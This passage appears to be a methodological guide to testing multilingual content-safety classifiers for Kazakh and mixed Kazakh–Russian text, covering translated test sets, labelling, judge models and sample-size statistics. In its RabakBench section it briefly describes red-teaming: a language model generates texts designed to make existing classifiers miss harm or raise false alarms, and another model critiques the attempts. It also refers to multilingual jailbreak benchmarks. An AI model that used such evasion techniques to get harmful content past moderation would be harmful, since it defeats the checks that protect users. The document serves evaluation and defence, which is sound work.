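The main advantage of translating test data is that the content stays the same across languages. If a classifier catches a request in Russian but misses an accurate Kazakh translation, the difference cannot be due to the topic. Separately written tests do not allow this comparison, because one may be harder than the other.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, also found imperfect translation good enough for labelling chatbots' answers. They first translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and concluded that judging safety "does not require high-quality translation". This is plausible for answers, since a page of instructions for making a weapon is still recognisable after a clumsy translation.

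Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate every prompt in MultiJail, their set of 315 prompts in ten languages, and had a separate group check a sample. They aimed for a pass rate above 97%, which could still leave about nine faulty prompts per language. Zhang and colleagues later found mistranslated slang, so some errors did get through. A prompt is often one sentence long, so a single wrong word can reverse its label.

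Some evidence suggests that translation errors have only a small effect on overall results. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in the other languages. The rates changed by at most 2.4 points when the analysis was limited to prompts whose two translations overlapped by a minimum amount. This filter could still miss errors, because the minimum was low and two translators can make the same mistake.

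*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also gives some support for translated tests. In the models it examined, literal translations and culturally localized prompts had similar internal representations, and both were only weakly connected to the representations the models use for safety in English. If classifiers behave the same way, a literal translation would expose part of the problem in a new language. However, the study is correlational, and it found that localized prompts also vary in ways that English safety training captures poorly.

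### What a translated test leaves out

As with CREST, a translated test may favour a classifier that learned from translations. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual training data of guard models such as PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard relies substantially on machine-translated English. A high score on a translated test shows that a classifier can handle machine-translated Kazakh, which is grammatical, correctly spelled and free of Russian.

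Machine translation into Kazakh has also been poor for anything but plain text. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on literary English and scored the Kazakh output with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Scores rose only from 1.32 to 3.25 as model size increased, and the researchers called both unusable. Today's models are much better, so these figures are out of date, but evaluators should still expect slang and jokes to translate less well than plain requests.

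Mixed Kazakh–Russian text is harder to produce by machine translation because there is little of it to train translation systems on. *Low-resource Machine Translation for Code-switched Kazakh-Russian Language Pair* (2025) reports that no public set of such sentences with translations existed, and presents one with 600 sentences, which is enough to test a system but not to train one.

A translated test also can't include harms missing from the original. One solution is to combine translation with other methods. LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages described in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), contains translated prompts, prompts that translators recreated for the local culture, and natively written ones. For Kazakh, *Qorǵau* already offers localized prompts, and Zaghouani and colleagues offer natively written ones. Scoring each type separately would show whether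 a classifier does well on translated prompts but badly on native ones.

### RabakBench: localization in Singapore

People in Singapore, like people in Kazakhstan, mix languages daily. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a safety test there called RabakBench in three stages, starting from Singlish, an English-based creole with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil words.

They first gathered 1,341 Singlish texts. Some were comments from local web forums, and others were forum comments rewritten as chatbot requests. For the rest, one language model generated texts meant to fool five existing classifiers, either harmless texts that they would flag or harmful ones that they would miss. A second model criticised its attempts, and a human reviewer discarded the unconvincing ones.

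Next came the labels. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples under a policy with six categories, and the researchers used those labels to choose among six language models. Their method leaves out one human at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the rest of the panel at least as well as that person did:

ρ = (1/m) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_i W_ij

Here m is the number of humans and n_j is the number of examples that person j labelled. W_ij is 1 if the model matches the other humans on example i at least as well as person j does, and 0 otherwise. A ρ of 0.8 means the model did at least as well as a human in 80% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so easy examples raise its score. The three best models then labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote. Their kappas against the human consensus were between 0.68 and 0.72.

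In the last stage, the researchers extended the test to Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Over three rounds of voting, language professionals chose or wrote the best translation of each of 20 Singlish examples, which then guided GPT-4o mini in translating the full set. Nine of the 20 final translations were machine-generated for Chinese and Tamil, but only two were for Malay, mainly because the annotators replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to keep the tone. Kazakh translators would also have to choose between standard spellings and the spellings people use when they type.

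Reviewers then rated 200 of the machine's translations in each language from 1 to 5, along with the 20 that people had approved.

| Average rating | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translations | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Approved translations | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |

Even the approved Tamil translations scored only 3.30. Chua and colleagues note that Singlish borrows slang from Hokkien and Malay that has no direct Tamil equivalent, and that only two people rated the Tamil translations and may have been strict. The labels in all three languages are copies of the Singlish ones, so a Tamil text whose meaning changed in translation still has the label of the Singlish original.

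The researchers ran 13 classifiers on the finished test. These are the F1 scores of six of them:

| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
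| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

WildGuard almost stops working in Tamil. Poor translation can't be the main reason, because Llama Guard 4 scored higher on the same Tamil texts than on the Singlish originals. An operator who tested WildGuard only in Singlish would not have discovered this failure.

The high scores are less informative because about 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any score in the table. Chua and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which flags more texts. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AWS Bedrock and Llama Guard 3, since both were among the five classifiers that the invented texts were designed to fool.

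Everyday phrases that sound harmful are hard to label. Chua and colleagues describe "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as a common expression of frustration that classifiers wrongly flag as self-harm. Yet their instructions to the labelling models include a sentence about failing exams and jumping down the track as an example of suicidal thoughts. A model that followed those instructions would label the phrase harmful, although the researchers consider it harmless. Kazakh presents the same difficulty when friends jokingly tell each other *өлтірем сені*, "I'll kill you", so the policy has to specify how to label such phrases before labelling starts.

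### What the sample has to include

Formal Kazakh is the easiest kind to collect but the least like chat. *KazakhTTS2* (2022), a speech dataset paper, notes that people rarely mix Kazakh and Russian in news, books or law, but in informal conversation they often mix them within a sentence and sometimes within a word. A test drawn from news articles would therefore contain almost no mixed text.

Mixed text is common in informal Kazakh writing. Of Yeshpanov's film reviews, 96,749 are in Russian, 2,639 in Kazakh and 1,114 mixed, so about 30% of the reviews that contain Kazakh also contain another language, usually Russian. Savelyev (2026), in *Loanword or Switch?*, trained a model to sort 331,468 Telegram comments and customer reviews from Kazakhstan. The model labelled 281,409 as Russian, 33,695 as Kazakh and 16,364 as mixed, so about 33% of those with any Kazakh were labelled mixed. That figure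 may be too high, because the model wrongly labelled about eight of the 300 single-language texts in its test set as mixed. At that rate across the whole collection, about half of its mixed labels would be wrong.

Both researchers count a text as mixed only if it switches language, not if it merely borrows a word. When Savelyev first searched Telegram for messages containing both Kazakh and Russian letters, he found 27,628, but only 460 of them met this rule. A safety test needs both texts that switch language and texts that only borrow words, because a borrowed slang word may be as likely to cause a classifier error as a change of language.

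The examples below come from Savelyev and from Yeshpanov and Varol.

| Form | Example | Evidence of how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakh with a borrowed Russian word | *Качествосы жақсы, арзан* ("Good quality, cheap") | Common, but not counted |
| Switch between languages | *Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді* ("Well done to the courier, delivered on time") | About 30% of film reviews containing Kazakh |
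| Latin script | *keremet* for *керемет* ("wonderful") | 1.5% of KazSAnDRA reviews are mostly or wholly in Latin letters |
| Both scripts together | *jok кітап* ("no books") | Another 3.7% contain some Latin letters, including brand names |
| Kazakh letters replaced by Russian ones | *Кушти* for *Күшті* ("Great") | Described as a usual variant, but not counted |

Missing Kazakh letters deserve particular attention in a safety test because replacing them with Russian ones can change a word's meaning. *Өл* means "die", but someone typing on a Russian keyboard will write *ол*, the ordinary word for "he" or "she". *Empire Amplifier* (2026) reports that much typed Kyrgyz omits its three non-Russian letters because they take extra effort to type. Kazakh has nine such letters.

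These messages are also easy to lose when collecting data. In Savelyev's tests, a language identifier labelled *кудай сактады* ("God protected us") as Kyrgyz, but labelled it as Kazakh once the spelling was corrected to *құдай сақтады*. An evaluator who used such a tool to find Kazakh messages would discard some of the hardest ones. Such messages can also be lost in cleaning. Yeshpanov and Varol removed emojis and punctuation and shortened repeated letters, which suited their purpose, but a safety test should keep messages as users typed them.

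Collecting reviews by hand can make a test too easy as well. Yeshpanov and Varol's sentiment classifier had F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.87 on the two sources collected by hand, and 0.77 and 0.80 on the two collected by software. They suspect that the collectors picked more readable reviews, with fewer errors and less Russian. The sources also covered different subjects, so this is only one possible reason for the gap. Selecting reviews at random would prevent collectors from choosing easier ones.

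There is less evidence on regional usage, and it mostly concerns Russian. Yeshpanov found that reviewers in Kazakhstan use Russian words that would puzzle a reader in Moscow, such as *токалка*, from the Kazakh for a junior wife, and *уят*, "shame". A Russian test from Russia would therefore miss part of what Russian speakers in Kazakhstan write. For Kazakh, an evaluator could recruit writers from the west, south and north and compare the results. If the service accepts voice messages, speech transcripts need a separate sample, because speech recognition adds errors. The reviews and comments were typed, so they don't show how often people dictate.

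### Who should label the messages

At least two native speakers should label each message independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The labelers should come from more than one region and age group, and they should include people who use Kazakh every day, since someone who mostly uses Russian may miss a Kazakh insult. They need to see the original message, not a translation.

Labelling errors are hard to find when one person works alone. Savelyev labelled 3,076 messages without a second annotator and calls this the resource's main weakness. Later, while examining a classifier's mistakes, he found that a message labelled as mixed, *Порог растет, а ЗП нет* ("The threshold is rising but pay isn't"), contains no Kazakh. Yeshpanov, who also worked alone, used a small GPT-4.1 model as a check. The model's labels matched 89.5% of his sentiment labels, with a kappa of 0.78. This is a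 reasonable way to find careless errors, but it can't show whether the annotator or the model is right when their labels differ.

Labellers should be able to read the policy in Kazakh. Otherwise each has to decide alone which Kazakh words count as, say, a threat or an incitement, and they may decide differently. Yeshpanov and Varol similarly call for sentiment guidelines written in and for Kazakh.

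A labelling policy written for another country can't just be translated, because it contains local decisions. RabakBench's instructions, for example, tell labellers to class abuse about sexuality as an insult rather than hate speech, on the grounds that sexuality is not a protected trait in Singapore. Whoever writes a Kazakh policy has to make their own decision on this and every similar question. Labellers can try the draft on 50 to 100 messages and discuss where they disagreed, and the policy's owner can then rewrite the unclear rules before the main round.

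The evaluator should then report the agreement measured before any discussion, separately for Kazakh, Russian and mixed text and for each category of harm. Overall agreement can be high even when labellers rarely agree about insults. Agreement after discussion is less useful. In RabakBench's translation workshops, overlap between annotators' choices for Chinese rose from 31% to 67% over three rounds, but the annotators also had fewer options to choose from each time.

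Some disputes will remain after a third person reviews them, because the policy is unclear or the message can be read in two ways. The evaluator can keep these in a separate group and calculate recall with and without them. Deleting them would leave only the easy cases and make the classifier look better than it is.

### Can a judge model do the labelling?

A judge model can label thousands of messages in an hour, but judges tend to be least reliable in the languages where human labellers are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that judges are less consistent in low-resource languages and often overestimate performance there. GPT-4o's labels in *Qorǵau* agreed with those of Kazakh annotators about 90% of the time, but that result covers only one judge and one policy, applied to chatbots' answers.

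*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen Guard and Gemma Guard, with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Qwen Guard is the classifier Qwen3Guard, and Gemma Guard is Gemma 3, a general chat model, with Llama Guard's instructions. Both judges also labelled answers from two 8-billion-parameter chat models to the full set of MultiJail prompts.

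| | Korean | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard's agreement with humans | 100% | 86% | 86% | 70% |
| Gemma Guard's agreement with humans | 88% | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1's unsafe answers, by Qwen Guard | 36.1% | 36.6% | 42.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1's unsafe answers, by Gemma Guard | 37.8% | 42.8% | 47.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 3's unsafe answers, by Qwen Guard | 11.0% | 17.0% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
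| Qwen 3's unsafe answers, by Gemma Guard | 10.7% | 32.0% | 50.0% | 72.9% |

The two judges give almost the same rates in Korean but lead to opposite conclusions in Swahili. For Llama 3.1, Swahili is the safest of the four languages according to Qwen Guard's labels and the least safe according to Gemma Guard's. A researcher who used only one judge would have seen no sign that the Swahili result was in doubt.

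Translation errors could have distorted the agreement figures, because the annotators read the Swahili, Bengali and Telugu answers in Korean translations by GPT-5. If a translation changed an answer's meaning, a judge that labelled the original correctly could be counted as wrong. Answers already in Korean needed no translation, which may explain part of the 30-point gap between Korean and Swahili. Deng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between GPT-4 and human labellers, but both worked from English translations, so the figure doesn't measure whether the translations were right.

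The gap between the two judges in Swahili does not depend on human labels at all. If one judge labels 72.9% of answers unsafe and the other 27.2%, they must disagree on at least 45.7% of them. On each of those answers only one judge can be right, so their average accuracy is at most

1 − 0.457 / 2 ≈ 77%

An evaluator could repeat this calculation for Kazakh in an afternoon. A large gap between the two judges' results would show that at least one judge is unreliable, but a small gap would be only weak evidence that both are reliable, because they could be making the same mistakes.

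*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement between judge and humans of over 92% across ten languages, with the details in an appendix. Such an average can hide one weak language, just as an average of classifiers' F1 scores can.

### Using one classifier to validate another

If a well-known classifier labels the Kazakh messages, measuring a new classifier against those labels shows only how often the two agree, because nobody knows the first classifier's error rates in Kazakh either.

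Suppose 100 messages are harmful. The classifier acting as judge labels 60 of them harmful, and the classifier under test flags 55 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Its measured recall is 55 out of 60, or 92%, but its true recall is 55%. The test data labels the 40 harmful messages that the judge missed as harmless, so the tested classifier's failure to flag them counts as correct.

This is most likely when the two share a base model or training data, since they will tend to miss the same slang and local harms. A better classifier could even score worse, because if it caught 20 of the 40 messages the judge had missed, the evaluator would record 20 false alarms.

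Human labels remove this circularity, and people don't have to label every message. An evaluator could run two judges with different base models, then have Kazakh speakers label every message on which the judges disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. Only the random sample can reveal harm that both judges missed, so it has to include plenty of messages that both labeled harmless. Those would include any Kazakh euphemisms, or threats typed without Kazakh letters, that neither judge caught.

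## How many examples and which measures are needed for each language?

A classifier's measured error rate on Kazakh messages labelled by native speakers may mean very little if the set is small. A recall of 90% looks the same whether it was measured on 20 harmful texts or 2,000, but with only 20, the classifier's true miss rate could be 30%.

### A minimum package

How many texts are enough depends on what the operator wants to claim. A reasonable minimum for one language might be:

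| What to report | Texts to label | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on prompts | 200 harmful prompts | About 4 points, if recall is near 90% |
| False positive rate on prompts | 1,000 harmless prompts | About 1.4 points, if the rate is near 5% |
| Both rates on chatbot answers | 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers | The same |
| Recall for any category of harm that could decide the launch | 145 harmful texts in that category | About 5 points |

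The first three rows total 2,400 texts, which would take each labeller about 40 hours at a minute per text. A crisis line would probably want more. Mixed Kazakh–Russian text needs its own rows. *BabelSafe* also reports results for disguised attacks and ordinary harmful requests separately.

The evaluator should measure every rate at the threshold the operator will use, and print the counts beside the percentages, as in "180 of 200 (90%)", so that readers can work out how uncertain each figure is. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched informally for psychology articles that reported such metrics for language models and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

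### What 200 harmful texts can establish

Suppose the classifier catches 180 of 200 harmful Kazakh texts. With a different 200 from the same source, it might have caught 174 or 186. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true recall. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value.

The textbook method takes the measured rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the method gives an interval of zero width, as if no doubt remained. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

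[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of texts behind it and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 180 out of 200, this gives

(0.9096 ± 0.0427) / 1.0192 = 0.851 to 0.934

so the true recall is probably between 85% and 93%. For recall, n counts only the harmful texts, and adding thousands of harmless ones would not narrow the interval. The same formula works for the false positive rate, with n as the number of harmless texts. If the classifier flags 45 of 900, the rate is 5%, with an interval of 3.8% to 6.6%.

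Narrower intervals require many more harmful texts. Anglin calculates that an evaluator who expects 90% recall needs about 145 for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 560 for a margin of 2.5.

F1 combines two rates, so the Wilson formula does not apply to it. Anglin suggests adding one imaginary text to each of the four cells (caught, missed, wrongly flagged and correctly passed), then drawing thousands of random samples from the enlarged set and using the middle 95% of their F1 scores as the confidence interval.

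All these methods assume that the texts are independent, which is doubtful if a few people wrote them. Each writer has habits that a classifier may handle well or badly every time. Anglin uses a standard correction, which divides the number of texts by

1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of texts per writer and ρ measures how much more alike the results are within one writer's texts than between writers. If 20 people each wrote 10 of the 200 harmful texts and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 200 texts are then worth about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 83% to 94%. Recruiting 100 people to write two texts each would avoid most of this loss.

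### When the classifier misses nothing

If a classifier catches all 100 harmful texts in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 100 is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates this limit for any test size: after n texts without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, an evaluator therefore needs about 300 harmful texts and no misses.

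Some researchers already report zeros this way. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in AI-generated text, reports an error rate of 0.0% for one model, with an interval reaching 2.1%. That limit comes from the Wilson formula, which gives a slightly higher limit than the rule of three.

Confidence intervals do not account for wrong labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a recheck of 1,420 apparent errors on English tests. The developers judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The corrected rate is probably too low, because the developers applied their own policy and rechecked only texts where the classifier and the label disagreed. They could not have found harmful texts that the classifier missed and that were also mislabelled as harmless. An evaluator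 who rechecks apparent errors in Kazakh should also recheck a random sample of texts where the classifier and the label agree.

### Ten categories of 20 texts

Results by type of harm are essential because a single recall figure can hide a category in which the classifier fails. But dividing 200 harmful texts evenly among ten categories leaves only 20 in each, too few to estimate recall precisely.

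| Caught out of 20 | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

The classifier could be equally good in all three of these categories. If its true recall were exactly 90% in each of the ten categories, there would still be a 76% chance that at least one would score 80% or lower, and a 73% chance that at least one would score 100%. The difference between its "weakest" and "strongest" categories would therefore usually be due to chance. If the evaluator also separated prompts from answers, each group would have ten texts, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true recall of 72%.

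The overall size of the test can't make up for this. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should calculate uncertainty separately for each part of a benchmark, because the parts measure different things. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, has 180 hidden test items but only about nine for each linguistic feature. It therefore sensibly makes claims only about the overall score and uses the smaller groups to look for problems.

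An evaluator of a Kazakh classifier could likewise give counts for most categories without ranking them. For the two or three categories that matter most, such as self-harm on a service for teenagers, the evaluator should plan before testing to collect about 145 texts each.

Adding texts to chosen categories distorts overall recall, so the evaluator has to weight the results by how common each kind of harm is in real traffic. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of threats and 50% of self-harm messages, and threats make up nine-tenths of the harm on the service and self-harm messages the rest. Its recall on the service is 90.5%, but a test with equal numbers of each would give 72.5%.

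### When harm is rare

Harmful messages usually make up a small share of what a chatbot receives, which lowers precision. If π is that share, called the prevalence, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 Kazakh messages are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them.

| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
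| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 495 | 990 |
| Precision | 15% | 8% |

At the 5% false-positive rate, five of every six flagged messages are harmless. The same classifier would have a precision of 95% on a test set with 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts. If 3% of Russian messages were harmful, its precision on them would be 36% with the same error rates. The evaluator should therefore calculate precision from the two error rates and the prevalence of harmful messages on the service, rather than use the test set's precision.

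For half of the flagged messages to be harmful at 1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%. Confirming a rate that low takes many harmless texts. If the classifier flags 9 of 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.7%, so precision could be between about 35% and 66%.

Recall is also hard to measure on real traffic when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, labellers would have to read about 20,000 random messages to find 200 harmful ones. Reading only the messages the classifier flagged would be quicker but would find none of the misses. A random sample of the messages it passed would contain few of them. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, the classifier passes 9,415 messages, of which 10 are harmful, so a random 1,000 would contain about one. If labellers found none, by the rule of three there could still be 28 misses among the 9,415, and recall could be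 as low as 76%.

A practical approach is to measure the false positive rate on real traffic and recall on a purpose-built set of harmful texts. That set will cover only the kinds of harm its writers thought of, which is another reason to recruit many writers.

### Is Kazakh as good as Russian?

A finding of "no significant difference" between two languages may mean only that the test was small. Suppose the classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful texts in Russian and 40 of 50 in Kazakh. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 16% of the time if the classifier's true recall were the same in both languages. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off, but its 95% confidence interval runs from recall being 4 percentage points higher in Kazakh to 24 points lower.

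The mistake is common in published work. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark in Chinese, English and Korean, compares results on a 200-item sample with results on the full dataset. All its p-values are above 0.05, and it concludes that this "statistically confirms" that the sample is representative. The sample may be representative, because the measured differences were also small, but p-values above 0.05 do not confirm it.

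To support the claim that Kazakh is as good as Russian, the evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof. Before testing, the operator chooses the largest shortfall in Kazakh recall that would be acceptable, say 5 points. The evaluator then calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit on the shortfall. If the limit is below 5 points, the evidence supports the claim. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If both languages truly have recall p and the margin is d, the number of harmful texts needed in each language is

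n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.645 sets a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a classifier whose shortfall equals the margin. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of supporting the claim when the two true recalls are equal. With p at 90% and d at 5 points, n is about 445.

| Largest acceptable shortfall | Texts per language, recall 90% | Texts per language, recall 80% |
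|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 111 | 198 |
| 5 points | 445 | 791 |
| 3 points | 1,237 | 2,198 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume no true difference in recall. If recall were really 90% in Russian and 88% in Kazakh, the evaluator would need about 1,340 texts per language to show that the shortfall was under 5 points. Strict equivalence means that recall in neither language is more than 5 points higher than in the other, and showing it takes about 617 texts per language even if the true recalls are identical.

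Sample sizes from other studies are a poor guide because those studies answer different questions. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of how to evaluate summaries, arrives at about 400 samples per language, but that figure is for detecting a correlation, so its closeness to 445 is a coincidence.

The choice of margin is a judgement about safety. If Russian recall is 90%, a 5-point margin allows the classifier to miss 15% of harmful content in Kazakh, compared with 10% in Russian, which is 50% more. The operator also needs to set a minimum for Kazakh itself, because Kazakh recall could match Russian recall and still be too low, for example if both were 60%. The minimum could require the lower end of the Kazakh interval to be above 85%, which a result of 180 out of 200 only just satisfies.

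False positives need their own comparison. If the false positive rate is 5%, showing that it is no more than 2 percentage points higher in Kazakh takes about 1,470 harmless texts per language.

### Using the same items in both languages

If each Kazakh text has a Russian counterpart, the evaluator can compare the results pair by pair and needs fewer texts. Suppose the classifier produces these results on 500 matched harmful texts:

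| | Kazakh caught | Kazakh missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian caught | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Russian missed | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

Recall is 90% in Russian and 88% in Kazakh. The 425 pairs caught in both languages and the 35 missed in both reveal nothing about which language does better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 40. With b pairs caught only in Russian and c only in Kazakh, it calculates

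χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference is not significant.

*Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) shows why it is useful to report the full set of counts. In one comparison, two ways of prompting a model were tested on 1,000 answers to maths problems in low-resource languages. The first method was right and the second wrong 64 times, and the reverse happened 63 times. Their total numbers of correct answers therefore differed by only one, although the methods had different results on 127 problems.

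McNemar's test looks for a difference, so a high p-value again cannot show that Kazakh is good enough. For that, the evaluator needs an interval for the paired shortfall, whose standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 1.26 points

The measured shortfall is 2 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 1.26, or 4.1 points. This is within the 5-point margin, so the data support the claim. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing between the two sets, the limit would have been 5.3 points and the same data would not have supported the claim.

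The saving depends on how often the results differ within a pair. If they differ in 8% of pairs, as here, and recall is truly equal, about 200 pairs give the same 80% power as 445 separate texts in each language. With three or more languages, the evaluator can draw repeated random samples of items, keeping all versions of each item together. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) uses 1,500 such samples, grouping each test question with its translations.

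The 500 matched questions in *Qorǵau* would suit this method once they have policy labels. Natively written Kazakh usually has no Russian counterpart, so testing on it requires a separate sample with the larger number of examples.

### Choosing a threshold and then checking it

A threshold chosen on Russian text may be wrong for Kazakh, so the evaluator needs Kazakh examples to set the threshold and separate ones to test it. The threshold that gives the best result on one sample does so partly because of that sample's quirks, and it will usually do a little worse on new messages.

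To set the threshold and test it on different texts, the evaluator can divide the labelled texts at random into two parts before looking at any scores. To aim for 90% recall, the evaluator could take 100 harmful Kazakh texts from one part, sort them by score and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If new harmful messages come from the same source, the chance that one scores below the threshold is 10 in 101, or 9.9%. The evaluator then fixes the threshold and measures recall and the false positive rate on the other part. If the operator changes the threshold because the results are too poor, the second part has become a tuning sample, and the next check needs new texts.

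When the examples are split into two parts, related texts have to stay together. If a prompt is in one part and its translation or a reworded copy is in the other, the check is too easy. *HaloGuard 1.0* kept each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all its translations on the same side of its split.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* tested a closely related method on classifiers for news topics and tweet sentiment in African languages. A threshold determines which labels are plausible enough to keep for each text, and it is set so that the right label should be among them 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the news classifier met that target on average but reached only 77.5% in Somali. With a separate threshold for each language, the rate was within about one percentage point of 90% in all 16 languages.

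Between 100 and 200 labelled examples per language were enough to set the threshold. With 20 examples, the results were right on average, but their standard deviation across random splits was 6 points, compared with 3 points for 100 examples and 2 for 200. The examples also had to resemble the texts the classifier would be used on. When the researchers set thresholds on the tweets' official development data and checked them on the official test data, Moroccan Arabic reached 79.8%, compared with 90% on random splits of the same tweets.

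These were deliberately lightweight sentiment classifiers, not safety classifiers, but the statistics should carry over, and so should one limitation. The sentiment model had never seen Tigrinya, and when it labeled Tigrinya tweets, only 37.6% of the labels that passed the shared confidence threshold were right, barely better than guessing among three options. A threshold set for Tigrinya met the 90% target only by sending 95% of the tweets to a person. If a classifier can't tell harmful Kazakh from harmless Kazakh, moving the threshold will only reduce missed harm by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

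Some classifiers return a label without a score. The evaluator can still use one sample to choose between settings, such as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, and another to check the choice.

### Languages that will never have a large test

The world has roughly 7,000 languages, and nobody is going to label 445 harmful texts in each. If offering any service in a language required a full test, speakers of small languages could lose access to useful tools because nobody had paid for the labels. This is a serious objection to the numbers above, though it is weaker for Kazakh, which has millions of speakers.

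A partial answer is to let results in related languages inform the estimate. An evaluator with results in several Turkic languages could treat them all as one group with one recall, which statisticians call complete pooling, or estimate each language entirely from its own data, which they call no pooling. Partial pooling lies between the two, as *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains, and it steadies estimates for groups with little data by borrowing information from the others. In its simplest form,

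estimate = w × (Kazakh result) + (1 − w) × (average of related languages)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true recall across languages, and s is the standard error of the Kazakh result. As the number of Kazakh texts grows, s shrinks and the Kazakh result gets more weight.

Suppose a classifier averages 85% recall in related languages, with τ at 5 points, and catches 70% of the harmful texts in a Kazakh test.

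| Harmful Kazakh texts | Caught | Weight on the Kazakh result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 37% | 79% |
| 500 | 350 | 86% | 72% |

With no Kazakh data, the pooled estimate of recall in Kazakh is the average recall in the other languages. With 50 Kazakh texts, the pooled interval is about 72% to 87%, narrower than the 56% to 81% from the Kazakh texts alone. But if true recall in Kazakh is 70%, the narrower interval excludes it.

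Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing any Kazakh results, the evaluator has no reason to expect the classifier to do better or worse on Kazakh than on the other languages in the group. This is debatable, because Turkish and Azerbaijani use Latin script and have far less Russian mixed in, while Kyrgyz is closer to Kazakh in both respects but may have even less training text. The method also needs enough tested languages to estimate τ, and three or four are hardly enough.

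On other tasks, differences between languages are quite predictable. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a partial pooling model to the scores of seven language models in 63 languages. After adjustment for language model and benchmark, the standard deviation between languages was about 8 points on tests of understanding and 9 on reasoning. Features such as script, language family and distance from English explained 79% of that variance for understanding and 92% for reasoning.

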